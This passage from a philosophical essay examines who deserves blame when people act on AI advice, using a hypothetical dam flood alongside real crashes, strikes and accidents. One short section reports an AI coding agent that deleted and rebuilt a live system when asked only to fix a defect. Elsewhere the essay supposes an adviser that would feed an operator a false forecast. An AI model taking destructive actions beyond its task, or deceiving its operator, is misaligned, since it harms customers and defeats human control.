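The dam operator is a cooked apple if an inquiry blames them for not choosing a staged release that they could not see. They are also a cooked apple if the display worked perfectly but the managers upstream had left no room in their reservoir, and the inquiry blames the operator for the flooded homes. The label does not excuse careless operators who claim it. An operator who ignored a warning on the screen was aware of the danger, able to act and free to decide, so they meet Devitt's conditions for blame however badly the owner ran the dam.

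### Three kinds of collateral damage

Collateral damage usually means harm to civilians that an attacker did not intend. In her 2013 book *Accountability for Killing*, Crawford argued that the phrase covers three kinds of harm with different implications for blame. Some of the harm is genuinely accidental. Some is systemic, meaning that an army's rules, training and routines keep producing it. Commanders foresee the third kind and accept it to achieve a military aim.

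Bazargan-Forward (2015), in a review of *Accountability for Killing*, explains where Crawford thinks systemic harm comes from. An army has to balance the safety of civilians against the success of the mission and the safety of its own troops. If its procedures consistently favour the mission and the troops, unplanned civilian deaths will follow. Suppose that soldiers at checkpoints have orders to fire on any car that has not stopped 30 metres away. If in one year they kill 20 drivers who misread a sign, the 30-metre rule is a large part of the explanation, even though each death looks like an accident on its own. Whoever keeps the rule can then foresee next year's deaths without knowing who will die.

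Devitt argues that AI can raise or lower all three kinds of harm, depending on how people design and configure it. The settings below illustrate this.

| Kind of harm | A setting that could lower it | A setting that could raise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental | An alert when someone walks into the target area | Alerts that are off by default because they slow the crew down |
| Systemic | Training the software to recognise hospitals as thoroughly as tanks | Training it almost entirely on military targets |
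| Foreseen but accepted | A low limit on the civilian deaths expected from one strike | A high limit |

Devitt cites a study in which the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, sorted more than 2,000 real incidents of civilian harm into 12 typical patterns and identified several ways AI might help, such as comparing an old estimate of who is near a target with new images, or detecting that the crew is following the wrong car. Tools like these also change what counts as an accident, because an army that declines to install a cheap alert can hardly blame bad luck for a death the alert could have prevented.

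The drowning at the dam was foreseen but accepted. The harm from the display's cut-off was systemic, because the cut-off would have hidden the same option in every similar flood. An inquiry limited to whether the operator had weighed the risks properly would never examine the cut-off.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes an operator who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

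Her example closest to the dam is the partial meltdown in 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and a relief valve then stuck open, which let more water drain away. The automatic controls had a reading of the water level in one crucial tank, but the control room had no gauge for it, a gap similar to the one in the dam operator's screen. The operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

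In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when the plane needed to point down, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this focus. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed, even though researchers have long known that people are bad at taking over suddenly.

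Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault. She adds that the public heard of the overdoses almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. She suggests that moral crumple zones usually form soon after a well-publicised accident. That would be bad for the dam operator, because the press could learn the operator's name within a day, while the cut-off might take months to find. But Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is.

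*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) extends the idea to rescue teams that combine people with swarms of robots. An operator might take the blame for approving a casualty's place in the treatment queue without being able to check it. This is closer to a forced choice than a reactor accident is, because treating one casualty first can mean leaving another to wait. One remedy the paper describes is a log that records both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which people blame an AI model rather than the institutions behind it.

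### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down and not watching the road. The crash was an avoidable failure rather than a forced choice, because braking in time would have harmed nobody.

Reports of the case do not support Devitt's claim that a judge found Vasquez solely liable and entirely blameworthy. A county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (WAMC, 2019), which had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and that the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no criminal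 trial decided how to divide responsibility between her and Uber.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide liability, came closer to dividing the blame. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Uber had good reason to expect a distracted driver. In the 11 months to February 2018, it had caught 18 of its operators breaking the rule against using phones. In autumn 2017, it had removed the second employee from each car, partly to run more cars. The board's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

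*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, treats Vasquez as a moral crumple zone. The term fits in that she alone faced criminal charges, but she had more control than it suggests. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and Vasquez knew the rule about phones. Uber's failures are a reason to blame Uber as well, and perhaps to blame her less, but they do not clear her. They would be a stronger excuse for an operator who had watched the road and still had no safe option.

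### The Kunduz hospital strike

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. This too was an error. The crew were looking for a Taliban site about 400 metres away, and nothing forced them to fire on the hospital.

Several things had gone wrong before the crew fired. According to Stars and Stripes (2016), they took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call and so left without the database of protected sites, which included the hospital. Afghan forces had supplied the right coordinates, but the aircraft's targeting system malfunctioned and directed the crew to an open field. The crew then relied on a physical description of the target and picked the wrong building. CBS News' *Pentagon announces punishments in deadly hospital attack* (2016) reports that they fired 211 shells in 29 minutes before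 commanders stopped them.

The military disciplined 16 people. The penalties ranged from retraining and letters of reprimand to removal from command, and nobody faced a court-martial. Devitt uses the case as an example of a moral crumple zone and says that no one at higher levels took responsibility for the systems involved, which is too strong because the 16 included a general. The list she quotes from a book by the journalist Jessica Donati consists of the general, the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground. The military therefore disciplined people up the chain of command for that operation, but apparently not whoever had let aircraft depend on receiving the database after take-off. MSF asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and, according to Donati, never got an answer.

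CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, announced that aircraft would now carry the database from the start. It also reported condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Loading a list before take-off is easy, and the military could have done it just as easily before the attack. This is good evidence that an earlier decision was at fault, though it does not prove that anyone was careless, because people often see a simple fix only after an accident.

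### Working backwards from the dam

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, offers a principle for tracing harm to earlier decisions. In one of her examples, a care-home robot that helps people stand adapts to each resident's preferences. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Porter argues that although nobody foresaw the harm, it is attributable to the people who took part in delegating the task, both those who used the robot at the care home and those who designed and approved it. In her view, they deserve blame only if they were negligent, left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or had no purpose good enough to justify it.

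At the dam, the owner and the software supplier had left the adviser to sort the options, so they must answer for what was hidden as a result. Whether they or anyone else deserves blame depends on what each could foresee and what a reasonable alternative would have required. The facts below are invented, but an inquiry would need facts of this kind.

Suppose a designer at the supplier had set the cut-off to remove any option that took more than an hour to lower the water, because operators had complained about clutter. This would have removed a staged release, which takes three hours. Although this flood was unpredictable, the designer could have foreseen that the best option would sometimes be slow. Showing the option with the lowest expected loss, however slow, might have taken a day of programming. This is the clearest case for blame, and the owner shares the blame if its managers accepted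 the display without asking what it left out.

Suppose that engineers had told the owner that spillway repairs costing £400,000 would keep the released water out of the six homes, and the finance director put the work off for five years. If there is a 2% chance each year of a flood that requires an open gate, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The homes are worth £1.8 million, so the expected damage is about £173,000, and there is also roughly a 1-in-100 chance that a resident dies. The delay saved only the interest on £400,000, about £87,000 at 4% a year, because the owner still had to do the work eventually. It was a bad decision even ignoring the risk to life. If the yearly chance of such a flood had been only 0.5%, the expected damage would have been about £45,000, and the finance director would have had a much better defence.

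A spillway channel exists to carry floodwater, so the council needed no expert to tell it that homes there might flood. Unless the town had no other land, refusing permission to build them would have done little harm. But the councillors who gave permission may have done so 30 years ago, and some may be dead. The present council can still be at fault for never warning the residents or offering to buy their homes. If the homes were there before the dam, the question is whether to blame whoever built the dam without moving the residents.

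Each of these people can also say they relied on the others. The council assumed the owner would maintain the spillway, and the finance director assumed the adviser would find a way to avoid using it. Such reliance is reasonable if someone has checked that the other safeguard works, but nobody at this dam seems to have done so.

### Whether blame disappears among many hands

Dozens of people had some part in these decisions, including testers, planners and the manager who signed the software contract. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility in organisations where many people contribute to decisions "the problem of many hands". If 30 people contributed to one death, each might claim only a thirtieth of the blame, a negligible share.

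This assumes that each person's blame shrinks as more people are found at fault. Compensation can work like that, but blame depends on what a person did and what they could have prevented. The six homes would almost certainly have stayed dry if the designer had shown the staged release or if the owner had repaired the spillway, and there would have been nothing to flood if there had been no homes in the channel. Changing any one of these decisions would have been enough to prevent the loss, so the finance director's carelessness does not make the designer less careless.

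Braham and van Hees distinguish two problems that are both called "many hands". In a responsibility void, people's combined actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, individuals are responsible for different features of the outcome. The dam is a case of fragmentation, because the council is responsible for the presence of the homes, the owner for the state of the spillway and the supplier for the hidden option. This leaves the households with three partial explanations, which a public inquiry could put together.

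A void, in which no individual seems responsible, is harder to deal with. Suppose nine directors had voted unanimously to postpone the repairs. None of them could have changed the result alone, so each can say that their vote made no difference. One reply is that the company is responsible for what its board decided. Crawford takes this approach to armies, which she calls "imperfect moral agents" because they have purposes, defined roles and procedures for making decisions, and can revise their own rules. Bazargan-Forward objects that this leaves victims with nobody to blame except an abstraction. He also thinks it is unnecessary, because members can be individually responsible for what they do together, to a degree that depends on their contribution, their role and their freedom to act otherwise.

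Bazargan-Forward's account works well for the nine directors, who all knew what they were voting for. It works less well where each person made a small, reasonable decision and the carelessness lay in how the decisions fitted together. There it makes sense to hold the company responsible, whether or not a company can literally deserve blame. The company can pay, open its records and change the display, and it will still exist after the people involved have left. To avoid the same problem next time, it could give one person the job of checking how the parts fit together. But a company that announces that "the organisation failed" should still say who made which decisions, so that blaming the organisation does not shield its directors.

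### When nobody is to blame for the lack of options

A defendant who says that a harm was unavoidable should also say when it became unavoidable. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, was assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service. It instead deleted and rebuilt the whole live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. This was a mistake, since the agent could have repaired the defect. Medsker and Virmani say that nobody could have stepped in once the deletion began. But Amazon could have prevented it, for instance by applying to the agent its rule that two people must approve such changes. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions were too broad. That explanation traces the outage to an earlier decision, but only to one involving the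 employee closest to the agent.

Some harms were unavoidable. If the storm alone forced the choice at the dam, the family has nobody to blame under the fourth view. Its defenders should accept this, since they claim only that blame belongs to careless earlier decisions *where there were any*. An inquiry under public pressure may be tempted to keep searching, and it will always find an earlier decision that could have been different, such as how high to build the dam, even if nobody was careless.

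The inquiry can use the test of foresight and cost to decide when to stop. Suppose that a higher dam would have cost £50 million more and would have made a difference only in a storm with a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. With the existing dam, opening the gate in such a storm causes £1.8 million of flood damage to homes and carries a 10% chance of one death. On average, the extra height would have prevented £180 of damage a year and one death every 100,000 years, so the builders were right not to pay for it.

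Earlier decisions can also remove a good option for a good reason. Perhaps the upstream managers kept their reservoir full during a drought because lowering it would have risked leaving a city without drinking water. They foresaw that a full reservoir would have less room for floodwater and judged this the lesser evil. If they judged correctly, they owe the six households an explanation, as the operator does, but deserve no more blame than the operator.

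## The view that the team or the machine can itself be blamed

An inquiry can examine every decision that led to a harm and find only small faults. On the fifth view, something other than an individual person can deserve blame in such cases. This view covers two separate claims. The first is that a group of people and AI systems can deserve blame as a group, and the second is that a machine can deserve it on its own. Someone could accept the first claim but reject the second, on the grounds that blaming the dam's adviser makes no more sense than blaming the dam's gate.

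### When a group is more at fault than anyone in it

Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, an essay on Oxford's AI ethics site, starts with Britain's infected blood scandal. The National Health Service gave thousands of patients blood products despite knowing they carried a significant risk of infection. Many doctors, managers and politicians made mistakes, but each may have contributed only a little, under pressure and without fully understanding the situation. Storrs-Fox thinks only a group, the British state, was fully culpable for such a great harm. Many philosophers call such bodies group agents because they act on their own goals.

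In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List uses the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* to show what can happen when only individuals are held legally responsible. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap.

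AI complicates the argument, because an agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of right and wrong. A dog that dirties the carpet isn't culpable, because it has no such grasp. A company can have this grasp through its employees, and Storrs-Fox thinks it can still do so after AI systems have replaced many of them. But it is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply that grasp to the act, which requires people in the right roles. If software ordered and distributed the infected blood and nobody was in a position to question it, the organisation might not be culpable for distributing it. An organisation would not necessarily escape blame by removing people, though, because somebody would have decided to remove them, and the organisation could be culpable for that decision.

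Storrs-Fox questions the suggestion of blaming only the human members, as a smaller group within the mixed one, because they may not form a group agent. The left-handed employees of a company have no goals and take no actions as a group, and replacing all the right-handed employees with AI would not change that.

A mixed group can even act on a judgement that none of its human members share. List cites mathematical results about how groups form judgements. Suppose, for example, that two engineers and an AI adviser vote on two questions, and the rule is to open the gate if a majority answers yes to each.

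| Member | Will the dam probably fail? | Can the channel carry the water? | So open the gate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Second engineer | No | Yes | No |
| AI adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The group, by majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gate opens although both engineers think it should stay closed. If opening it was a mistake, each engineer can truthfully say they were against it, and it seems natural to say that the control room made the mistake. Whoever wrote the voting rule would still bear some responsibility.

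### Whether an operator and an adviser form a group agent

List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. Firms and states count as agents because we cannot make sense of their behaviour without treating them this way. Workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a shared project do not form a group agent, since their individual aims explain what they do. A human-machine team therefore need not be a group agent, even if its members talk to each other and work towards a shared goal.

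Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, gives a more detailed test for which organisations can bear moral duties. The dam's operator and adviser fail most of it, but the company that owns the dam passes it.

| What the group needs | Operator and adviser | The dam's owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An identity beyond that of its members | No | Yes, as a registered company |
| A procedure that can reach decisions its members disagree with, and review its own reasons | No, because the operator decides alone | Yes, through its board |
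| A way to carry out decisions | Yes, the gate controls | Yes, its staff and equipment |
| An identity over time | Barely, since the operator goes home at the end of the shift | Yes, even if every director leaves |
| A conception of itself as a unit | Doubtful, even if the operator says "we" | Yes |

The gate opened because the operator believed the screen and wanted to save the town. This explanation doesn't require the pair to have beliefs of its own. Erskine excludes "coalitions of the willing", the informal alliances that states form to fight a war, for a similar reason. These coalitions have no formal structure for making decisions, so responsibility stays with the states in them.

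So if any group is to blame at the dam, it is the owner, which may include both the operator and the adviser as parts. On Storrs-Fox's account, the owner can be culpable for the hidden staged release if someone there was in a position to review the display's cut-off. A permanent control room with its own voting rule, like the one with two engineers, comes closer to being a group agent itself.

### Whether a machine can be responsible on its own

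List argues that group agents are already a kind of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. If a company can be responsible, there seems to be no reason in principle why a computer could not be. List proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- Moral agency: it can judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
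- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to judge its options, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it can choose between the options.

The dam's adviser had the knowledge, since it calculated the staged release. But it could not open the gate, and a program that ranks options by a formula does not judge right and wrong. List does not claim that any existing machine qualifies, and does not think we may call a machine responsible merely because nobody else is. A hurricane is not responsible for the enormous damage it can do, even when no human is at fault.

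Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, sets a less demanding standard for machines. Tigard starts with our practices of holding one another responsible and looks for ways to extend some of them to machines, whereas people usually assume that we should first find out whether someone *is* responsible. In a passage quoted in *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023), Tigard says that AI systems cannot suffer as we do but should still face consequences for harmful behaviour. They might one day learn from their mistakes through something like reinforcement learning, which trains programs with rewards and penalties. In a follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard adds that AI is too unlike us to bear the same sorts of responsibility as a person.

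With that limit, Tigard's proposal is hard to object to, but it covers less than most people mean by blame. We can correct a machine without blaming it, as a mechanic does when adjusting a car's brakes. Our practices can also be wrong about who is responsible. If a court convicts the wrong person, we later say they were innocent all along, which suggests that responsibility does not depend only on how others treat us.

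Erskine argues that present machines lack the "reflexive autonomy" that blame requires. This is a machine's capacity to reflect on the algorithms that guide it, revise them, and choose differently for reasons of its own. Without this capacity, its acts are not its own. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that can find, track and attack targets by itself, is autonomous only in a much weaker sense. AIhub distinguishes a system that works without step-by-step instructions from one that follows moral principles it has endorsed on reflection, and says that no current AI does the latter. An AI agent that rewrote its own code because someone wanted it to run faster would also fail Erskine's test, since the reason for the change would be someone else's.

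Erskine allows that a future machine could pass. Hakli and Mäkelä rule this out in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* because they think an engineered product cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. List would answer that parents shape their children, but adult children are still agents in their own right. The comparison is imperfect because parents have much less control over a child's goals than designers have over a program's. But the difference is one of degree, and designers might have only loose control over some future systems.

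Even if such machines are possible, they pose practical problems. List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on the proposal, considers the demand for moral AI too onerous, partly because moral AI is so difficult to build. Erskine's analysis also suggests that a machine with reflexive autonomy could decide to reject our moral rules. The owner of a dam would be unlikely to want an adviser that might do so during a flood.

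### Freedom on loan from the user

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think that before we ask who is responsible for a machine's acts, we should ask what entitles the machine to act without supervision. In their view, people have a right to pursue their plans without interference, but this right comes with a duty to respect the same right in others. Those who breach the duty lose some of their own freedom, which is why the state may punish them. A machine cannot recognise such a duty, so it has no right to act freely. When it acts unsupervised, it uses a right lent by its user, who must answer for what it does and compensate anyone it harms. The user can be a person, a company or a state.

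They compare the user to a manager who gives an analyst access to sensitive data, which the analyst then leaks by mistake. The manager is responsible for hiring the analyst and giving them access. The analyst would share that responsibility, but a machine could not. Still, the user's responsibility is limited, like that of someone who helps an old man load furniture into his car and later learns that the man was stealing it. The helper meant no harm but has to answer for helping.

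This suits forced choices better than most theories of blame, because the user can owe an answer and compensation without having been careless. If a manufacturer was negligent, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would hold it responsible in the ordinary way. It is less clear who counts as the user. The dam's operator used the adviser every day, but the owner installed it to protect its own property and could have removed it. The owner is the better candidate, since an employee who has to work with a program has not really lent it anything.

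Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also object to blaming the team. They argue that spreading responsibility over a whole group may mean nobody is held accountable, and that a member might be blamed for something they neither intended nor carelessly allowed. Both dangers are real for a loose group such as the operator and the adviser, but smaller for a company, which can be held responsible as a single body while an inquiry separately works out what each employee did.

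### AI agents and legal personhood

The idea of borrowed freedom works only if some person or company gave the machine its freedom. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI agents with no identifiable owner, where a search for a responsible person or company may fail. It recommends developing ways to hold the agent itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable. Responsibility can also be unclear when an agent has an owner. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people often treat the owner as responsible, but that agents do not reliably act as if they were accountable to that owner. Agents also respond to competing cues from other people, and when they trigger one another's actions, responsibility becomes hard to assign. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that an agent, which is not a legal person, could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible.

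One proposed solution is to make some machines legal persons, as companies already are. In 2017 a European Parliament report, which List discusses, recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, making them responsible for making good any damage they caused. But a program's boundaries are harder to define than a company's. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether every version of a machine would be responsible for what one of them did. If the supplier had installed the same adviser at 50 dams, a court would have to decide whether it was punishing one copy or all 50.

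Pope Leo XIV opposed the idea in a speech to AI scientists on October 30, 2026. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims "to confront a faceless entity" (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). In the last of the speech's five main points, which Marcus reproduces in *Report from the Vatican* (2026), the Pope also called for independent oversight and for appropriate remedies when AI causes harm.

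The dam case shows why the warning is reasonable. Suppose the owner could register the adviser as a legal person, give it a fund of £100,000 and leave it to compensate the six households, whose homes cost £1.8 million to replace. The households would recover less than 6% of their loss. List would prevent this by requiring such systems or their representatives to have enough assets or insurance. But the owner would then be paying for the adviser's insurance, and it would be simpler for the owner to insure itself.

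The case for personhood is stronger when a machine has no owner, though somebody would still have to provide the money. Storrs-Fox suggests instead that we should often require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups, so that there is a group to hold responsible. But refusing to treat machines as persons does not ensure that the right people answer for them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mock-jury experiment in which people who could no longer assign fault to the AI often assigned it to the user or the victim instead.

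### What blaming the team would achieve

If opening the gate was right, and nobody had carelessly removed a better option, the team did nothing wrong, so there is nothing to blame it for. A group is not to blame merely because a harm is large. The households may still want an apology, money and some assurance about the next flood, and it matters whether the team itself could provide any of these.

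Only the operator in the pair can apologise, so an apology from the team would in practice come from the operator. The owner can apologise through a representative, as the British state and the NHS did when the prime minister and the chief executive of NHS England apologised for the infected blood scandal. If the decision was right, the apology need not admit fault.

The pair has no money either, so the operator or the owner would have to pay any compensation charged to the team. For systems that cannot be responsible agents, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm the system does even if nobody was at fault. If the law applied this to harm done on a system's advice and placed the liability on the dam's owner, the six households could be compensated without proving that opening the gate was wrong, which it probably was not. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence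 and Liability* objects that agreements to transfer liability can fill a gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. The dam's owner meets that condition because it authorised the use of the gate and benefited when the gate opened.

Talk of blaming the team could also make the next decision worse. Erskine warns of "misplaced responsibility", where people feel that a machine bears some of their responsibility although it cannot bear any. An operator who believes that "the team decides" may check the screen less carefully or not phone the upstream reservoir.

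The adviser can change, and the supplier could correct the cut-off in every copy. But penalising the adviser because a resident drowned, as a crude version of Tigard's suggestion might involve, would make it more likely to recommend keeping the gate closed, which was by far the more dangerous option in this flood. Engineers should instead train it on whether its advice was right given the information available at the time, including whether it showed the operator every option worth considering.

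## Whether the human had a real choice

Under most of the five views, the operator owes the households at least an explanation. This assumes that the operator chose to open the gate, which Walker-Munro and Assaad question. Suppose a machine presents a situation in a way that makes only one option seem reasonable to the person using it, and the person takes that option. Did the person decide, or had the machine's presentation already determined the choice, perhaps inadvertently?

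The dam operator's choice was easy to predict from the screen, which listed 36 expected deaths for one option and 0.1 for the other, but that does not show that the machine made the decision. A sober driver will predictably brake for a child in the road, and the driver still decides to brake. If people made no decision when the answer was obvious, nobody would deserve credit for doing the right thing when the reasons for it were overwhelming. A better reason to doubt that the operator had a real choice is that the screen left something out.

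### Why a lack of alternatives might remove blame

According to the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) collects the arguments for it. The simplest is that people often accept the inability to do otherwise as an excuse. If Kurt steals John's lunch, we normally blame him, but not if we learn that a bully forced him or that someone had brainwashed him. It also seems unfair to blame anyone for what they could not avoid. Another argument uses the rule that "ought" implies "can". Blaming Kristin for robbing a bank implies that she ought not to have robbed it, and she had that duty only if she could have refrained.

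These arguments excuse the dam operator only for failing to keep everyone safe, which neither option on the screen allowed. They do not excuse the flooding of the six homes, which a closed gate would have prevented.

Cases like Kurt's are also weaker evidence for the principle than they seem. A brainwashed thief lacks alternatives, but he may also be unable to think clearly, and critics of the principle can say that this inability is what excuses him. To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which a person thinks clearly and acts for their own reasons but has no alternative.

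### Frankfurt's counterexample

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagines that a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is very good at telling what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would use a threat, a potion or hypnosis to make him decide to do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black's readiness to intervene does not help explain what Jones did, so it cannot excuse him.

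In a footnote, Frankfurt adds that a programmed machine could take Black's place. Suppose the dam's adviser tracks the operator's cursor. If the cursor ever moved towards "keep closed", the adviser would replace the forecast with a false one so alarming that no operator could resist opening the gate. The operator reads the true forecast and opens the gate to save the town, so the false one never appears. The operator would have opened the gate whatever their first inclination. The households would have good reason to be angry with the supplier if they found out, but the unused false forecast would not excuse the operator.

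Some philosophers still hold that responsibility depends on having had alternatives. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, argues that a person is responsible for an act only if there has been *some* occasion on which they were able to act otherwise. As worded, this condition does not require an alternative at the time of the act. Almost any adult would seem to meet it, so it does not settle much about responsibility for an act on one night at a dam.

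Frankfurt proposes a more useful replacement, which is that a person is not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. A natural way to apply this is to ask whether the person would have acted differently if the missing option had been available. Jones would have done the same thing without Black, but the dam operator would have chosen the staged release if they had seen it, and the six homes would have stayed dry. The missing option therefore helps explain the flooding, and Frankfurt's example does not defeat the operator's excuse.

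This suggests an answer to Walker-Munro and Assaad. The operator decided to open the gate instead of keeping it closed, and can give reasons for that decision. But nobody in the control room decided to open it instead of using a staged release, because nobody there knew a staged release was possible. The display left out that option because of a cut-off that a person had set. In the version of the case where no staged release existed, the operator made the whole choice.

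### One option, one acceptable option and coercion

People say "I had no choice" in quite different situations. If the gate's motor had jammed with the gate open, the operator would have had no real option, and the flooding would not have been their act. An operator whose screen has a single working button has almost as little choice if the gate will open whether or not anyone presses it.

On the night of the flood, the operator had two options and only one was acceptable, which is a much weaker excuse than having no alternative. The encyclopedia entry discusses whether a man who hands his wallet to a mugger could have refused. He controlled his arm and knew what refusing involved, so in one sense he could. But he was rational and valued his life far more than his money, so in another sense he could not. According to the entry, there is no clear answer, and the force of a threat varies by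 degree, with no obvious point at which it removes the alternatives. When the operator says "I couldn't leave it closed", though, they are mostly expressing a judgement about 40 lives. It would be strange to count that judgement as a loss of freedom, since we would hope for it from anyone in the job.

Coercion requires somebody who uses a threat to get their way. Suppose a developer wants the channel cleared and threatens to kill the operator's son unless the gate opens. Frankfurt describes several ways a person might respond to a threat after already deciding to do what it demands. One man is so stubborn that he ignores the threat and carries on as planned. Another panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. A third would have given in to the threat, but acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt excuses only the man who panicked, because only in his case does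 the threat explain the act. By this test, an operator who acted on an earlier decision to open the gate for the town's sake could not use the developer's threat as an excuse.

A flood can frighten an operator as much as a threat can, but it does not coerce them, because it has no aims. The operator who opens the gate to save the town is doing what they want to do in the circumstances, whereas the panicking father is doing what the developer wants. The people who earlier removed the operator's good options did not coerce the operator either, unless they did it to get the homes flooded.

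### A measure of blame

These distinctions leave open how much a bad alternative should reduce blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a formula. It gives an act a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1 for one particular harm, by comparing the act with each alternative in turn:

score = rise in the chance of the harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

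The rise is the chance of the harm given the act minus its chance given the alternative, or zero if the act made the harm less likely. The extra cost also counts as zero if the alternative would have had a lower cost than the act. N is a constant that must be larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest score of any alternative.

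Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner lower a person's blame score when the alternative would have required a large sacrifice. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob acted, but Bob's score is still close to 0 with a suitable value of N, the parameter that sets how much the sacrifice reduces blame.

For the dam, suppose the harm is "six homes flooded", costs are measured in expected deaths, and N is 40. Suppose also that the homes stay dry if the gate stays closed. Opening the gate then raises the chance of flooding them from 0 to 1. Keeping it closed would have led to 35.9 more expected deaths (36 − 0.1). The operator's score is therefore 1 × (40 − 35.9) ÷ 40, or about 0.10.

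Now suppose the operator knew about the staged release. It would also have kept the homes dry, with 0.04 expected deaths, slightly fewer than opening the gate. It adds no expected deaths that would lower the score, which is therefore 1.

Cases in between depend on what the operator should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always use the person's own probabilities. For a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings, they would use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading them. Suppose the operator's training had explained that the display omits slow options and that there is a 30% chance the upstream reservoir has room. Phoning the reservoir first would then have cut the chance of flooding the homes from 1 to 0.7 with almost no effort, which gives a score of 0.3.

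| What the operator knew or should have known | Alternative with the highest score | Rise in the chance of flooding | Extra expected deaths | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the two options on the screen | Keep the gate closed | 1 | 35.9 | 0.10 |
| A 30% chance that the reservoir had room | Phone the reservoir first | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A staged release was possible | Staged release | 1 | 0 | 1 |

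For the harm "a resident drowns", the first and last scores fall to about 0.01 and 0.1, because opening the gate had only a 10% chance of causing a death. The scores depend only on the chances before the act, so they are the same whether or not anyone drowned.

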